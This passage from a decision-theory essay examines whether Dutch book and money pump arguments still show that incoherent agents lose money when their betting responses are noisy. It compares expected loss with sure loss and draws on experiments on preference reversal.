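The original trembling agent is in the middle column, so every claim except the first is true of her. The agent who buys only 40 per cent of the time usually doesn't lose in a given round, but she still has an expected loss in every world.

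The expected loss can be calculated separately for each world. If H is true, the trembling agent gains 0.45 on the H ticket with probability 0.9 and loses 0.55 on the not-H ticket with probability 0.9, so her expected net gain is 0.405 − 0.495 = −0.09. If H is false, the tickets swap roles and the result is the same. The expected loss therefore doesn't depend on the probability of H. This matters because the agent's own credences are incoherent, so averaging over worlds would raise the question of whose probabilities to use.

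For the long-run claim, suppose the rounds are independent and her disposition stays the same. After a hundred rounds, the trembling agent has lost 9 dollars on average, and the chance that she hasn't lost money overall is well under one in a thousand. That chance never reaches zero, because she might buy only the winning ticket in every round. A bookie may not be able to count on so many independent rounds.

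If the Dutch book argument applied only to agents who face a sure loss, it would, oddly, stop applying as soon as there was any noise in an agent's choices. An agent who buys each ticket with probability 0.999 ends up with both 99.8 per cent of the time and loses just under ten cents on average. She doesn't face a sure loss, and neither does someone who buys each ticket half the time. An agent who always buys both does face one, even though her behaviour is practically the same as the first agent's. Expected loss is a more sensible measure of exposure because it changes gradually as the noise grows.

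However, an incoherent agent with noisy responses does not always have an expected loss in every world. Suppose the agent buys the ticket on H with probability 0.9 but the ticket on not-H with probability only 0.7. If H is false, she loses 0.18 on average. If H is true, she gains 0.02 on average, because she often holds only the winning ticket. In general, with acceptance probabilities a and b at prices x and y, her expected loss is ax + by − a if H is true and ax + by − b if H is false. Both are positive only if ax + by is greater than the larger of a and b.

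The bookie can correct the imbalance by selling a bigger ticket on not-H that pays 9/7 of a dollar at 9/7 of the price. On average she then holds equal amounts of both tickets, and her expected loss is again 0.09 in each world. This works if the size of the ticket doesn't affect how often she buys it. That is true for trembles but not for random errors, because a bigger ticket offers her a bigger surplus. According to Armendt's *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993), the bookie in the ordinary argument needs to vary the stakes only to turn tiny losses into larger ones. Against a noisy agent, he may need to vary them to have an expected profit in both worlds.

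Her lapses must also be unrelated to whether H is true. If she bought the winning ticket with probability 0.95 and the losing one with probability 0.75, she would gain 0.015 on average either way. But such responses carry information about H, so calling them noise would be misleading.

A bookie who wants the highest average profit need not offer the five-cent discount. At a price of 0.55, an agent whose random error is t = 0.05 buys each ticket with probability 0.73 and loses 0.073 on average. At 0.60 she buys only half the time, but the pair costs her 0.20 more than it pays, so her average loss rises to 0.10. At 0.65 her average loss falls to 0.081 because she refuses more often. The bookie's average profit is highest at exactly 0.60, the price at which he is least able to predict whether she will buy.

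### Why it matters which tickets she refuses together

The probability of 0.81 that the trembling agent buys both tickets came from assuming that her lapses are independent. Without that assumption, if she accepts each ticket with probability 0.9, the probability that she buys both can be anything from 0.80 to 0.90.

| How her refusals are related | Both tickets | Exactly one | Neither | Expected loss in each world |
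|---|---|---|---|---|
| She never refuses both | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| She refuses both or neither | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the bottom row she either loses ten cents or keeps her money. The bookie could produce these outcomes by selling the tickets as a package for $1.10, so that she gives one answer for the pair. But he would then be asking her to pay $1.10 for a guaranteed dollar, and she might notice this and value the package at less than $1.20, the sum of her values for the separate tickets.

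The expected loss stays at 0.09 throughout because expected payoffs add up whether or not her purchases are independent, as in the proof of the converse theorem. The bookie therefore needs only the acceptance probability of each ticket to work out her expected loss in each world. But to tell whether she is sure to lose, he needs to know which combinations of purchases are possible.

An agent with random credences shows how much the two can differ. Half the time she has credence 0.4 in H and 0.6 in not-H, and half the time the reverse. Like the earlier agent with credences of 0.7 and 0.3, she always buys exactly one ticket at 0.55 if she makes a single draw for both tickets, and she buys both a quarter of the time if she makes a fresh draw for each.

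With a single draw, she gains 0.45 half the time and loses 0.55 half the time in either world, for an average loss of 0.05. With fresh draws, she is equally likely to lose 0.10 on the pair, gain 0.45, lose 0.55, or break even, which also averages to a loss of 0.05. Both of her credence functions are coherent, so an expected loss in every world can't by itself show that an agent's credences are incoherent.

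Whether a real person would draw once or twice may depend on how the bookie describes the bets. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people judged that an English word is more likely to end in "ing" than to have "n" as its second-last letter, even though every word that ends in "ing" has "n" in that position. Icard suggests that they may have sampled words separately for each question without noticing the connection. The bias here is systematic, because "ing" words are easier to recall, but separate sampling would also produce fresh draws. If someone considers one ticket on "the train will be late" and another on "the train will arrive by noon", she may well draw a separate sample for each.

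Armendt discusses an older worry that sounds similar. Making bets takes time, so an agent who ends up with a losing set may have changed her mind between one bet and the next. He finds this worry weak, because beliefs persist from one moment to the next and the betting story can assume that they stay stable long enough for the bookie to finish. Even if he is right, an agent with random errors may refuse the second ticket without any change in her credences. The bookie can be sure of selling her both tickets only if her *responses* are stable, and the nature of belief doesn't guarantee that.

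### Posting prices and answering offers

So far the bookie has named the tickets and the prices, and the agent has responded. In many versions of the argument, the agent goes first. In *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, the agent must post odds on every proposition and accept bets of any size for or against it. Armendt's agent also announces his betting rates and commits himself to them, as Mr B did in the earlier example from *The subjective theory*. Zollman and Dorst treat posting odds and responding to prices as separate set-ups.

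When the agent posts prices, the noise affects the numbers she announces. Suppose her underlying price for each ticket is 0.60, and each posted price has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. If she posts 0.63 for H and 0.54 for not-H, the bookie sells her both tickets for 1.17 and pays out 1.00, so she loses 0.17 whether or not H is true. Very rarely, she might post 0.48 and 0.49. The bookie would then buy both tickets from her for 0.97 and she would pay out 1.00, losing 0.03.

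If she posts prices p and q, she loses |p + q − 1| for certain, because the bookie sees their sum before he decides whether to buy or sell. He doesn't need to know anything about H. As Zollman and Dorst observe of a similar strategy, the agent herself supplied the information he uses. Noise doesn't protect her here, because she is safe only if her prices add up to exactly 1, and with continuous errors the probability of that is zero. Her prices add up to 1.20 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and her average guaranteed loss is about 0.20.

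The same calculation gives an average guaranteed loss of about 0.056 for an agent whose underlying prices are 0.50 and 0.50. Those prices are coherent, but the ones she posts almost never are. So the posted-price version restores the sure loss for the noisy incoherent agent, but the noisy coherent agent then faces one too.

A gap between buying and selling prices reduces this problem. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* also considers an agent who offers one rate for betting on a proposition and a less generous one for betting against it, much like a dealer's bid and ask prices. Suppose the two agents above will buy a ticket only at 0.05 below their noisy price and sell it only at 0.05 above. The bookie can then guarantee a profit only if the noisy prices add up to more than 1.10 or less than 0.90. The average loss in the table counts occasions with no guaranteed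 loss as zero.

| Underlying prices | Single price: chance of a sure loss | Single price: average loss | With a gap: chance of a sure loss | With a gap: average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 | 0.056 | 0.16 | 0.005 |

The gap protects the coherent agent from most of its errors but still leaves the incoherent agent exposed most of the time. How well it does both depends on how well its size suits the size of the noise.

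How the two errors are related matters more for posted prices than it did for offers. Consider again the agent whose credences are 0.4 and 0.6 or the reverse. If she draws once and posts the result, her prices always add up to 1, and the bookie can't guarantee himself a profit. If she makes a fresh draw for each price, half the time she posts 0.4 and 0.4 or 0.6 and 0.6, and either pair loses her 0.20 for certain. Her average guaranteed loss is 0.10 with fresh draws and zero with a single draw, whereas her expected loss from the offers at 0.55 was the same in both cases.

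An incoherent agent might try to protect herself by adjusting her prices before she posts them. Zollman and Dorst consider an agent with credences 0.75 and 0.75 who divides each by their sum and posts 0.50 and 0.50. They reply that if she does this only when she meets a bookie, she is avoiding the test, and if she does it whenever she acts, the adjusted numbers are her real credences. An agent who knows that her prices contain random errors has a better reason to adjust them. If she is about to post 0.52 and 0.53, she has good reason to think that at least one is wrong. But the same adjustment would also make 0.60 and 0.60 coherent, so it can hide an incoherent disposition as easily as it can correct an error.

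Some defenders of the Dutch book argument begin with a "forced betting" situation, in which the agent must post prices and her opponent chooses the size and direction of the bets. Jackson and Pargetter argued in 1976 that incoherence is irrational in this situation, then tried to extend the conclusion to belief in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an opponent could choose directions that give the agent a sure gain, so the argument about forced betting needs an opponent who is trying to win. It adds that even against such an opponent, incoherent prices needn't cost the agent anything if she is allowed to refuse bets. An agent with noisy responses refuses bets unintentionally, but she can't do so when betting is forced.

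Noise therefore blocks a sure loss only when it occurs after the bookie has committed. In the posted-price version, no noise can occur later because the agent is committed to her prices. Suppose she posts 0.63 and 0.54 as before, but each sale has a one-in-ten chance of falling through because she forgets to pay. The bookie has to decide what to sell before he knows which sales will go through. If only the sale of the ticket on H goes through, and H is true, she gains 0.37.

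## Can a more patient or better informed bookie restore the loss?

A bookie who sells tickets one at a time to a noisy agent can't be sure she will buy the whole set. He can respond by playing many rounds, changing the sizes of the tickets, repeating any offer she refuses, or cancelling every sale unless she buys everything. Each method brings him closer to a sure profit but relies on something the original argument didn't need.

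### Playing many rounds

The trembling agent, who buys each ticket with probability 0.9, loses an average of 0.09 a round, with a standard deviation of 0.213. Over n independent rounds, her expected total loss is 0.09n and its standard deviation is 0.213√n, so the expected loss grows faster than the spread.

| Rounds | Average total loss | Standard deviation | Chance that she is not behind |
|---|---|---|---|
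| 1 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 1.80 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 9.00 | 2.13 | Less than 0.0001 |

A bookie who only wants to finish ahead has a better chance with one round than with five. If the agent buys both tickets in all five rounds, she loses 0.50, but refusing just one losing ticket saves her 0.55, which is enough to put her ahead. After a hundred rounds the bookie is almost certain to be ahead, though still not guaranteed to be.

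These figures assume that her lapses in different rounds are independent. Suppose instead that she decides once whether to buy each ticket and repeats those decisions all day. A hundred rounds then amount to one round with hundred-dollar tickets, and she still has a 0.10 chance of avoiding a loss. If her credences drift slowly, as people's estimates seem to, a hundred rounds in one afternoon are equivalent to fewer independent rounds.

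Repetition magnifies average gains as well as average losses. Suppose another agent buys the ticket on H with probability 0.95 and the ticket on not-H with probability 0.60, both at 0.55. If H is true, her average result per round is 0.95 × 0.45 − 0.60 × 0.55 = +0.0975, so after a hundred rounds she is nearly ten dollars ahead on average. If H is false, she is about 25 dollars behind on average. Before playing many rounds, the bookie has to make sure that she loses on average whether H is true or false.

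### Resizing the tickets

He can do this by dividing the size of each ticket by the probability that she buys it. The ticket on H now pays $1/0.95, or about $1.05, and costs $0.58. The ticket on not-H pays $1/0.60, or about $1.67, and costs $0.92. She buys the larger ticket less often, so on average she holds one dollar of potential payout on each side.

The method works for any Dutch book. Let B₁, ..., Bₙ be bets whose payoffs add up to a loss in every world, and let the agent accept Bᵢ with probability aᵢ. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* writes the payoff of a bet as its stake multiplied by a term that depends only on the price and the world. If the bookie divides the stake by aᵢ, he therefore divides the payoff in every world by aᵢ too. The agent's expected payoff in world w is then

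a₁ × B₁(w)/a₁ + ... + aₙ × Bₙ(w)/aₙ = B₁(w) + ... + Bₙ(w) < 0.

Her average loss in each world equals what an agent with fixed responses would have lost on the original bets. The proof doesn't assume that her responses are independent. It also doesn't use her credences, so it applies equally to a coherent agent who sometimes accepts bad bets.

The advantage is greater for books with many bets. *A Dutch Book theorem for partial subjective probability* uses four bets to prove additivity for propositions that can both be true. Suppose an agent values tickets on A and on B at 0.50 each, a ticket on "A or B" at 0.70 and a ticket on "A and B" at 0.40. The bookie sells her the "A or B" ticket for 0.69 and the "A and B" ticket for 0.39, and buys tickets on A and on B from her for 0.51 each. The payoffs always cancel, so she loses 0.06 if she agrees to all four trades. If she agrees to each trade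 independently with probability 0.9, she makes all four only 66 per cent of the time. Resizing the trades still gives her an average loss of 0.06 in every world.

However, the resized tickets are no longer a Dutch book. The next table shows what happens to the agent with acceptance probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 if her responses are independent.

| What she buys | Probability | Net result if H is true | Net result if H is false |
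|---|---|---|---|
| Both tickets | 0.57 | −0.44 | +0.17 |
| Only the ticket on H | 0.38 | +0.47 | −0.58 |
| Only the ticket on not-H | 0.03 | −0.92 | +0.75 |
| Neither ticket | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | −0.10 | −0.10 |

If H is false, she gains money when she accepts everything, and she comes out ahead 60 per cent of the time. The original pair guaranteed a loss if she bought both tickets. The bookie has given up that guarantee for a loss on average, whether H is true or false.

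The result depends on four conditions. The bookie must know the acceptance probabilities. None of them can be zero, because no stake compensates for a bet that the agent never takes. They must also be the same in every world and must not change with the stakes.

An agent with random errors, as before, doesn't meet the last condition. If her noise is t = 0.05 and she accepts the tickets with probabilities 0.95 and 0.60 at a price of 0.55, she values them at about 0.70 and 0.57. Once the bookie resizes the tickets, her probabilities of buying them become 0.96 and 0.66. She now loses 0.15 on average if H is true and 0.06 if H is false, so he still profits in both worlds, but only by luck. A more careful bookie would choose each ticket's size so that the size times the probability that she buys it at that size equals 1. For this agent the right sizes are 1.05 and 1.54, which bring her average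 loss back to 0.10 in each world.

In the random error model, such a size exists for any bet she judges favourable, because a bigger ticket increases both the amount she holds when she buys and how often she buys. So the fourth condition isn't essential, but without it the bookie needs to know her whole acceptance curve. There is also a problem if she is so reluctant that she takes a bet only one time in a hundred. The bookie then has to offer a hundred-dollar version of a one-dollar ticket, and we can no longer safely assume that every dollar matters to her equally.

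### Repeating a refused offer

The bookie can repeat a refused offer instead of changing the tickets. Wlodek Rabinowicz introduced a persistent trader of this kind into the money pump to deal with agents who foresee the loss. Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* illustrates the idea with Jones, who starts with vanilla ice cream but prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. Rabinowicz's trader makes exactly three offers and repeats any offer she refuses, so refusing the first trade no longer guarantees that she keeps her vanilla. Jones reasons backwards from the final offer, accepts all three trades, and ends up with her original vanilla and less money.

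This trader is persistent enough to guarantee a pure loss for an agent with foresight, but not for one whose choices are noisy. If Jones refuses each trade by accident one time in ten, she completes the cycle of three with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. After a single refusal she finishes with chocolate and less money, which is not a pure loss. To guarantee one, the trader would have to keep making offers until she had accepted three, which takes 3/0.9, or about 3.3, offers on average.

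A ticket that the agent accepts with probability a takes 1/a offers on average to sell, or about 1.1 offers if a is 0.9. If the bookie offers each ticket up to three times, he sells both to the trembling agent with probability 0.998, in which case she loses exactly ten cents in either world. With no limit on the number of offers, she eventually buys both with probability 1. This still isn't a sure loss as defined earlier, because an endless run of refusals is possible, although it has probability zero. But it is closer to a sure loss than anything that resizing achieves.

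A patient bookie can still lose 0.45 if he sells the ticket on H for 0.55 and H turns out to be true before he sells the ticket on not-H. Suppose again that the agent accepts the ticket on H with probability 0.95 and the ticket on not-H with probability 0.60. The chance that she refuses his next offer is 0.40 if he sells the ticket on H first, but only 0.05 if he sells the ticket on not-H first. He should therefore start with the ticket she is less likely to buy. He can't remove the risk altogether unless H stays unsettled until he has sold both tickets.

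Repeating the offers also helps the bookie only if the agent's response is drawn anew each time. Suppose she has two coherent credence functions, one giving 0.7 to H and 0.3 to not-H and the other the reverse. If she draws one of them for the whole encounter, she buys only the ticket on the proposition it favours, however often the bookie offers both. If she draws again for every offer, he soon sells her both tickets. People may also remember their first answer and stick to it.

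Dougherty's version of the pump explicitly relies on a related assumption, that the agent's choices do not causally influence each other. He suggests that this is guaranteed if her choices leave her later preferences unchanged and she chooses solely on the basis of her preferences. An agent who trembles doesn't meet the second condition, but her lapses can still be independent. Independence is more seriously threatened if an agent who hears the same offer repeatedly starts to wonder why the bookie is so keen to sell.

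### Cancelling incomplete sets

The bookie can avoid the risk of selling only one of the two tickets by agreeing with the agent that neither sale stands unless she accepts both. If she accepts each ticket with probability 0.9, independently, she loses 0.10 with probability 0.81 and otherwise loses nothing. She can no longer gain by accidentally buying only the winning ticket.

This is a weak Dutch book, extended to cover her responses. She gains in no world, whatever her responses, and she loses in every world if she accepts both tickets. Her average loss is 0.081 instead of 0.09, but the bookie no longer needs to know her acceptance probabilities. He needs only a positive chance that she accepts both. If he also repeats the offer until she does, the probability that she has lost ten cents after three attempts is 0.993. Neither her losses nor his gains depend on whether H is true.

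This appears to be the bookie's best method because it makes the agent's loss very likely and a gain impossible, but the condition changes what he is offering. An ordinary ticket on H pays a dollar if H is true, whatever else the agent buys. Under the condition, she can never hold that ticket alone. Suppose she has already accepted the ticket on H. If she also accepts the ticket on not-H, she is certain to lose ten cents, and if she declines it, she neither gains nor loses. Her credence in not-H doesn't affect either result.

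In effect, the bookie is selling her the earlier $1.10 package and requiring her to agree twice. With a random error of t = 0.05, an agent who values the pair at $1.20 would accept it with probability 0.88. One who recognises that it pays exactly a dollar would accept with probability 0.12, for an average loss of little more than a cent per offer. The bookie therefore learns little about how she will respond to conditional tickets by measuring how often she accepts ordinary ones. He could keep the condition secret, but then she would be agreeing to different contracts from the ones she thinks she was offered, and her loss would be evidence of his dishonesty as much as of her incoherence.

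A defender might reply that she ought to respond the same way to both descriptions of the pair, and that treating them differently is the defect Ramsey had in mind. That may be right, but the defect is then an inconsistency in her valuations, which she would have even if nobody ever sold her both tickets.

### What the bookie has to know

The standard argument stipulates that the bookie knows the agent's credences, and a philosopher who uses him only as a device can stipulate that he knows her acceptance probabilities too. Monroe does something similar with a "stochastic money pump", in which an experimenter has identified a subject's preferences, and the process behind her noise, by asking well-chosen questions. He offers to sell her, for 55.50, a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 10 or 100, and if she buys it he offers to buy it back for 54.50. Monroe imagines three subjects,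 one with random preferences, one with random errors and one who trembles. Each agrees to each trade with probability 0.408, so the experimenter extracts one unit of money with probability 0.408², or about 0.167, whatever the source of the noise.

If the claim is that incoherent people really would lose money, the bookie needs a way to learn what his scheme requires him to know. Conditional sales require very little knowledge, and repeated offers only slightly more. Resizing requires the probability that the agent buys each ticket, although a rough estimate can be enough. Suppose the bookie knows that she buys the ticket on H with probability 0.95, and estimates the probability for not-H from a series of test offers. The true value is 0.60 and each ticket costs 0.55. His resized tickets lose her money on average in both worlds if his estimate is between 0.49 and 0.73. Fifty test offers give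 him about a 91 per cent chance of an estimate in that range, and a hundred give him 98 per cent.

The task is harder when the agent is only slightly incoherent. If the bookie could charge no more than 0.51 for each ticket, with the same acceptance probabilities, his estimate would have to fall between 0.58 and 0.62, and he would need about 1,600 test offers for a 95 per cent chance of success. The number of offers needed to measure her noise therefore protects such an agent more than the noise itself does.

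A bookie could shorten the process by pooling answers from many similar people. He could then trade once with each of a hundred people, instead of a hundred times with one, and be almost certain to make money overall. But each person would still have a 0.10 chance of avoiding a loss, so no individual customer would be almost certain to lose.

### Whether the agent stays the same

The long-run calculations all assume that losing doesn't change the agent's disposition. Experiments on *preference reversal* give some idea of whether it would. In these experiments, people choose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a lower chance of a larger prize, and also price each bet. Many choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, which leaves them open to a money pump.

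Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, describes how Berg and colleagues ran such a pump with real money in 1985. Suppose someone chose the safer bet, but priced it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The experimenter sold her the riskier bet for $5, exchanged it for the safer one and bought that back for $3. She lost $2 of the $7 she had started with. The experimenter told participants only that he could make any trades consistent with their answers. He traded after all the answers were in, so he never risked holding an incomplete set, and he learned everything he needed from those answers. Participants who went through the pump averaged 2.42 reversals in the first run and 1.60 in the second. Without the pump, the average fell only from 1.89 to 1.68.

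Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, ran an experiment that consisted entirely of a money pump. According to Braga, participants knew they would have to make any trades their answers implied. Anyone whose price ranking contradicted her choice lost money on a cycle of trades and then answered the same questions again, and this repeated until her answers agreed. Of 83 participants, 29 reversed on the first pair of bets, and they needed 1.7 cycles on average before they stopped. Only 5 of them reversed on the second pair, and none on the third.

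The figure of 1.7 is weak evidence of rapid learning, because noise alone could produce a similar figure. If every participant had reversed at random with a constant probability of 29/83, those who reversed once would have needed about 1.5 cycles on average to give a consistent answer by chance. The later pairs are better evidence. If the 29 had kept reversing at that rate, and the later pairs were equally tempting, about ten of them would have reversed on each pair. The number instead fell to five and then to none, which suggests that their dispositions had changed.

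A bookie who needs a hundred rounds, or even fifty test offers, is unlikely to get them from people who learn this quickly. The comparison isn't exact, because Chu and Chu's participants priced gambles with known probabilities, whereas the Dutch book argument concerns a person's own credences. Their mistakes also tended to go in one direction, and people may find such a bias easier to correct than a random lapse. Still, the results count against assuming that an exploited agent will keep choosing the same way.

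The bookie might delay settlement so that the agent makes all her purchases before she sees any loss. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, find it unsurprising that people are sobered by an obvious loss within minutes of the choice that caused it. They add that ordinary people rarely meet such transparent money pumps outside confidence tricks, and probably protect themselves more with simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than with consistent preferences. But delay may not keep the agent ignorant. They also describe an experiment by Cherry and Shogren in which hypothetical examples of a money pump changed people's answers without any real loss.

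Experience seems to reduce inconsistencies less when nobody operates a money pump. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without one, the gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept to sell it shrank over time, but preference reversal did not. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that "just enough" exposure to repeated auctions removed the usual reversals, but that further exposure produced the opposite kind, in which people choose the riskier bet and price the safer one higher. Participants tended to lower their bids after bad results, and there was little sign that they were following earlier market prices.

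People who react to losses in this way may still be inconsistent. A bookie could exploit their new reversals by running his trades in the opposite order. He would sell the safer bet at its high price, exchange it for the riskier one and buy that back at a low price. He would first have to notice that his customer had changed, and he could no longer use his earlier estimates of how often she accepts each trade.

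## Why do coherent agents lose money too when their responses are noisy?

Suppose the bookie offers his two tickets, at 0.55 each, to a coherent agent with credence 0.5 in H and 0.5 in not-H. She thinks each ticket costs five cents too much, so with fixed responses she would refuse both, but noise leads her to buy each one with probability 0.2. (A tremble probability of 0.4 would have this effect, and so would a random error of t = 0.036.) If H is true, she gains 0.45 on the H ticket with probability 0.2 and loses 0.55 on the not-H ticket with the same probability, so her average result is 0.09 − 0.11 = −0.02. If H is false, she gains on the not-H ticket and loses on the H ticket instead, so she has an expected loss of two cents either way, even though she is coherent.

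The converse theorem doesn't cover a coherent agent with noisy responses, because she sometimes takes bets she considers bad. If she buys each ticket with probability a at price x, her average loss is a(2x − 1). Her credences affect this loss only through a. Anyone with an equal chance of buying each ticket at more than fifty cents has an expected loss, and if the two chances differ, the bookie can resize the tickets as before. Hájek's comparison with mortality therefore applies again. If nearly everyone is exposed to expected loss, exposure alone is no argument against incoherence.

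When the bookie makes offers, the coherent agent still doesn't face a sure loss, because she might make no mistakes or, if her credences are random, draw the same coherent function every time. She would then hold only bets that a single coherent credence function favours, and by the converse theorem those can't lose in every world. If she has to post prices, however, random errors can make her lose money for certain. Most noisy incoherent agents don't face a sure loss either, so hardly any noisy agent is defective by that standard, though nearly all are if the standard is expected loss.

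### The stochastic money pump

In Monroe's stochastic money pump, a lottery is sold to a person at 55.50 and bought back at 54.50. People whose underlying preferences are perfectly orderly also lose money this way. His three subjects, Amy, Beth and Cate, are equally likely to lose money but differ in the noise in their choices.

Beth values the lottery at 55 but makes random errors with a scale of 1.35. Each trade costs her 0.50 by her own valuation, so she accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.50/1.35)), or about 0.408. Cate also values the lottery at 55, but she trembles on 81.6 per cent of her choices and picks the worse option in half of those cases, so she accepts with the same probability. Amy draws her attitude to risk afresh for each choice, from a bell-shaped distribution centred on indifference to risk. On 40.8 per cent of draws she likes risk enough to value the lottery above 55.50,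 and on another 40.8 per cent she dislikes it enough to value the lottery below 54.50. The pump works if she likes risk when she buys and dislikes it when she sells.

To measure how the trades affect the subjects' welfare, Monroe values each option at the sure sum of money that the subject likes equally well. He then scores each choice as the value of the chosen option minus the value of the best alternative. Beth and Cate score −0.50 for buying and −0.50 for selling back, a total of −1, which matches the unit of money they lost. Amy can't have a negative score, because she always takes the option she likes best at the time. After a completed pump, she has one unit less money but more welfare by this measure.

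Adding trembles to Amy's random preferences doesn't remove the problem. A fourth subject, Emma, has both, and has a 23.3 per cent chance of losing the unit. Monroe calculates a 3.9 per cent chance that she loses it through two trades she really preferred. His calculation ignores that she is more likely to make a trade when she prefers it, and correcting for this raises the figure to 5.8 per cent.

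Monroe concludes that economists shouldn't use random preference models for choices between gambles, even if these models fit the data better. He argues that a theory suitable for judging choices must describe a person who has been stripped of assets as worse off.

That seems to be an objection to the scoring more than to the model. Suppose Amy values the lottery at 57 when she buys it and at 53 when she sells it. Scored by her valuation at the time, each trade gains her 1.50, for a total of 3. But she no longer owns the lottery, so its value should cancel out, and it does if we use one valuation for both trades. At 57, she gains 1.50 by buying and loses 2.50 by selling. At 53, she loses 2.50 by buying and gains 1.50 by selling. Either way, she loses one unit overall. Every preference she could have drawn ranks more money above less, so a defender of the model can say she is worse off by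 all her own standards and still deny that either trade was a mistake when she made it.

The scoring is also odd for Beth, because she earns 0.50 whenever she turns down the lottery, even though nothing changes hands. On average, she scores +0.13 for meeting the experimenter, while the value of what she owns falls by 0.29.

Monroe also argues that people should be willing to correct choices that conflict with a sound theory once they see the conflict. His example is Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory. At a 1952 conference in Paris, Maurice Allais got Savage to make choices that violated his own axioms, and Savage replied that he had made a mistake and would change them. In Monroe's version, people see the conflict through trading in a market, as in Chu and Chu's experiment, where reversals disappeared with repeated trading. Trembles and random errors could shrink with such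 experience, but Amy has no mistaken choice to correct.

Her attitude to risk could still become more stable. If it varied half as much, the experimenter would succeed with probability 0.10 instead of 0.167. A random preference model can therefore describe learning, but as a change in the person's preferences rather than the removal of mistakes.

Much the same holds for random credences. Suppose an agent draws a credence of 0.6 in H and buys the ticket on H for 55 cents, then draws a credence of 0.6 in not-H and buys the ticket on not-H for the same price. Each of her credence functions is coherent, so on each of them the pair is worth exactly a dollar, ten cents less than she paid. But this agent is easier to criticize than Amy. A person can be bold on one occasion and cautious on the next without being wrong either time, whereas credences are supposed to reflect evidence, and this agent's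 credence changed when her evidence did not.

### Equal noise, different credences

If coherent and incoherent agents both lose money, the incoherent ones may still lose more. To compare them fairly, we can give each agent the same random error. The bookie sells each agent two tickets at the same price, one that pays a dollar if H is true and one that pays a dollar if H is false. For each agent, he chooses the price that makes her lose the most on average.

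With t = 0.05 and switching prices of 0.60 for both tickets, the bookie's best price is 0.60, as before, and the agent loses 0.10 on average. If her switching prices are both 0.50, his best price is about 0.564, at which she buys each ticket with probability 0.22 and loses 0.028 on average.

For a common switching price c of at least 0.50, the largest expected loss is 2tw, where w is the solution of

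w + ln w = (c − 0.50)/t − 1.

For c = 0.60 and t = 0.05, the right-hand side is 1, so w is 1 and the loss is 0.10. For c = 0.50 and the same t, the right-hand side is −1, so w is about 0.278. The next table gives the results for other amounts of noise.

| Noise t | Largest expected loss, switching prices 0.60 and 0.60 | Largest expected loss, switching prices 0.50 and 0.50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
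| None (limit) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 0.117 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.162 | 0.111 | 0.05 |

A little noise reduces the incoherent agent's loss but makes the coherent agent lose money. The incoherent agent's loss is smallest at a noise level of t = 0.05 and rises with more noise, because a very noisy agent sometimes buys at prices she considers too high. At t = 0.20, the bookie charges her 0.78 for each ticket.

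The coherent agent's loss doesn't depend on its credences being one half. An agent with switching prices of 0.70 and 0.30 also loses 0.028 at t = 0.05 if the bookie charges 0.764 and 0.364. The loss depends on the amount of noise, and enough noise can have a larger effect than incoherence, since a coherent agent with t = 0.20 loses more than an incoherent one with t = 0.05.

The comparison also depends on the kind of noise. An agent who trembles one time in five has a one-in-ten chance of buying a ticket at any price, so her expected loss has no upper limit. If the bookie can't charge more than a dollar per ticket, his maximum average gain is just under 0.18 from a trembling agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6, and 0.10 from one with 0.5 and 0.5. Another agent has credences of 0.4 and 0.6 or the reverse, with equal probability. Both credence functions are coherent, but she loses almost 0.10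 on average if each ticket costs just under 0.60, which is practically as much as the incoherent agent with random errors loses at t = 0.05.

### Grading incoherence by the size of the loss

Without noise, the two agents' largest losses are 0.20 and 0, which match an established measure of incoherence. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) divide the sure loss by the size of the bets and take the highest ratio that any set of bets can produce. They divide by the size of the bets because a bookie who doubles every ticket doubles the loss without changing the agent's credences.

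The size of a single bet can be its face value, the most the agent could lose on it, or the most her opponent could lose on it. The size of a set of bets can be the sum of the individual sizes or the largest of them. An agent who will pay 0.60 for each of the two tickets loses 0.20 for certain, and dividing that loss by each of the six possible sizes gives six different degrees of incoherence.

| Size of each ticket | Adding the sizes | Taking the largest |
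|---|---|---|
| Face value (1.00) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The most she could lose (0.60) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The most her opponent could lose (0.40) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The choice of what to divide by can change how agents compare. Suppose one person will pay $1.01 for a ticket that is certain to pay $1, and another will pay $1.50. If we divide by the most each could lose, both have a degree of 1, because each is certain to lose that amount. If we divide by face value, their degrees are 0.01 and 0.50, which is surely closer to what we wanted to know.

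In *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021), De Bona and Staffel instead limit the stake on each bet to 1. The largest sure loss then equals the smallest total change that would make the agent's credences coherent. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6 it is 0.20, since lowering each by 0.10 would make them coherent. The comparison of noisy agents also used one-dollar tickets, so it reduces to this measure as the noise disappears. With equal random errors, an agent who is more incoherent by this measure also has a larger maximum expected loss.

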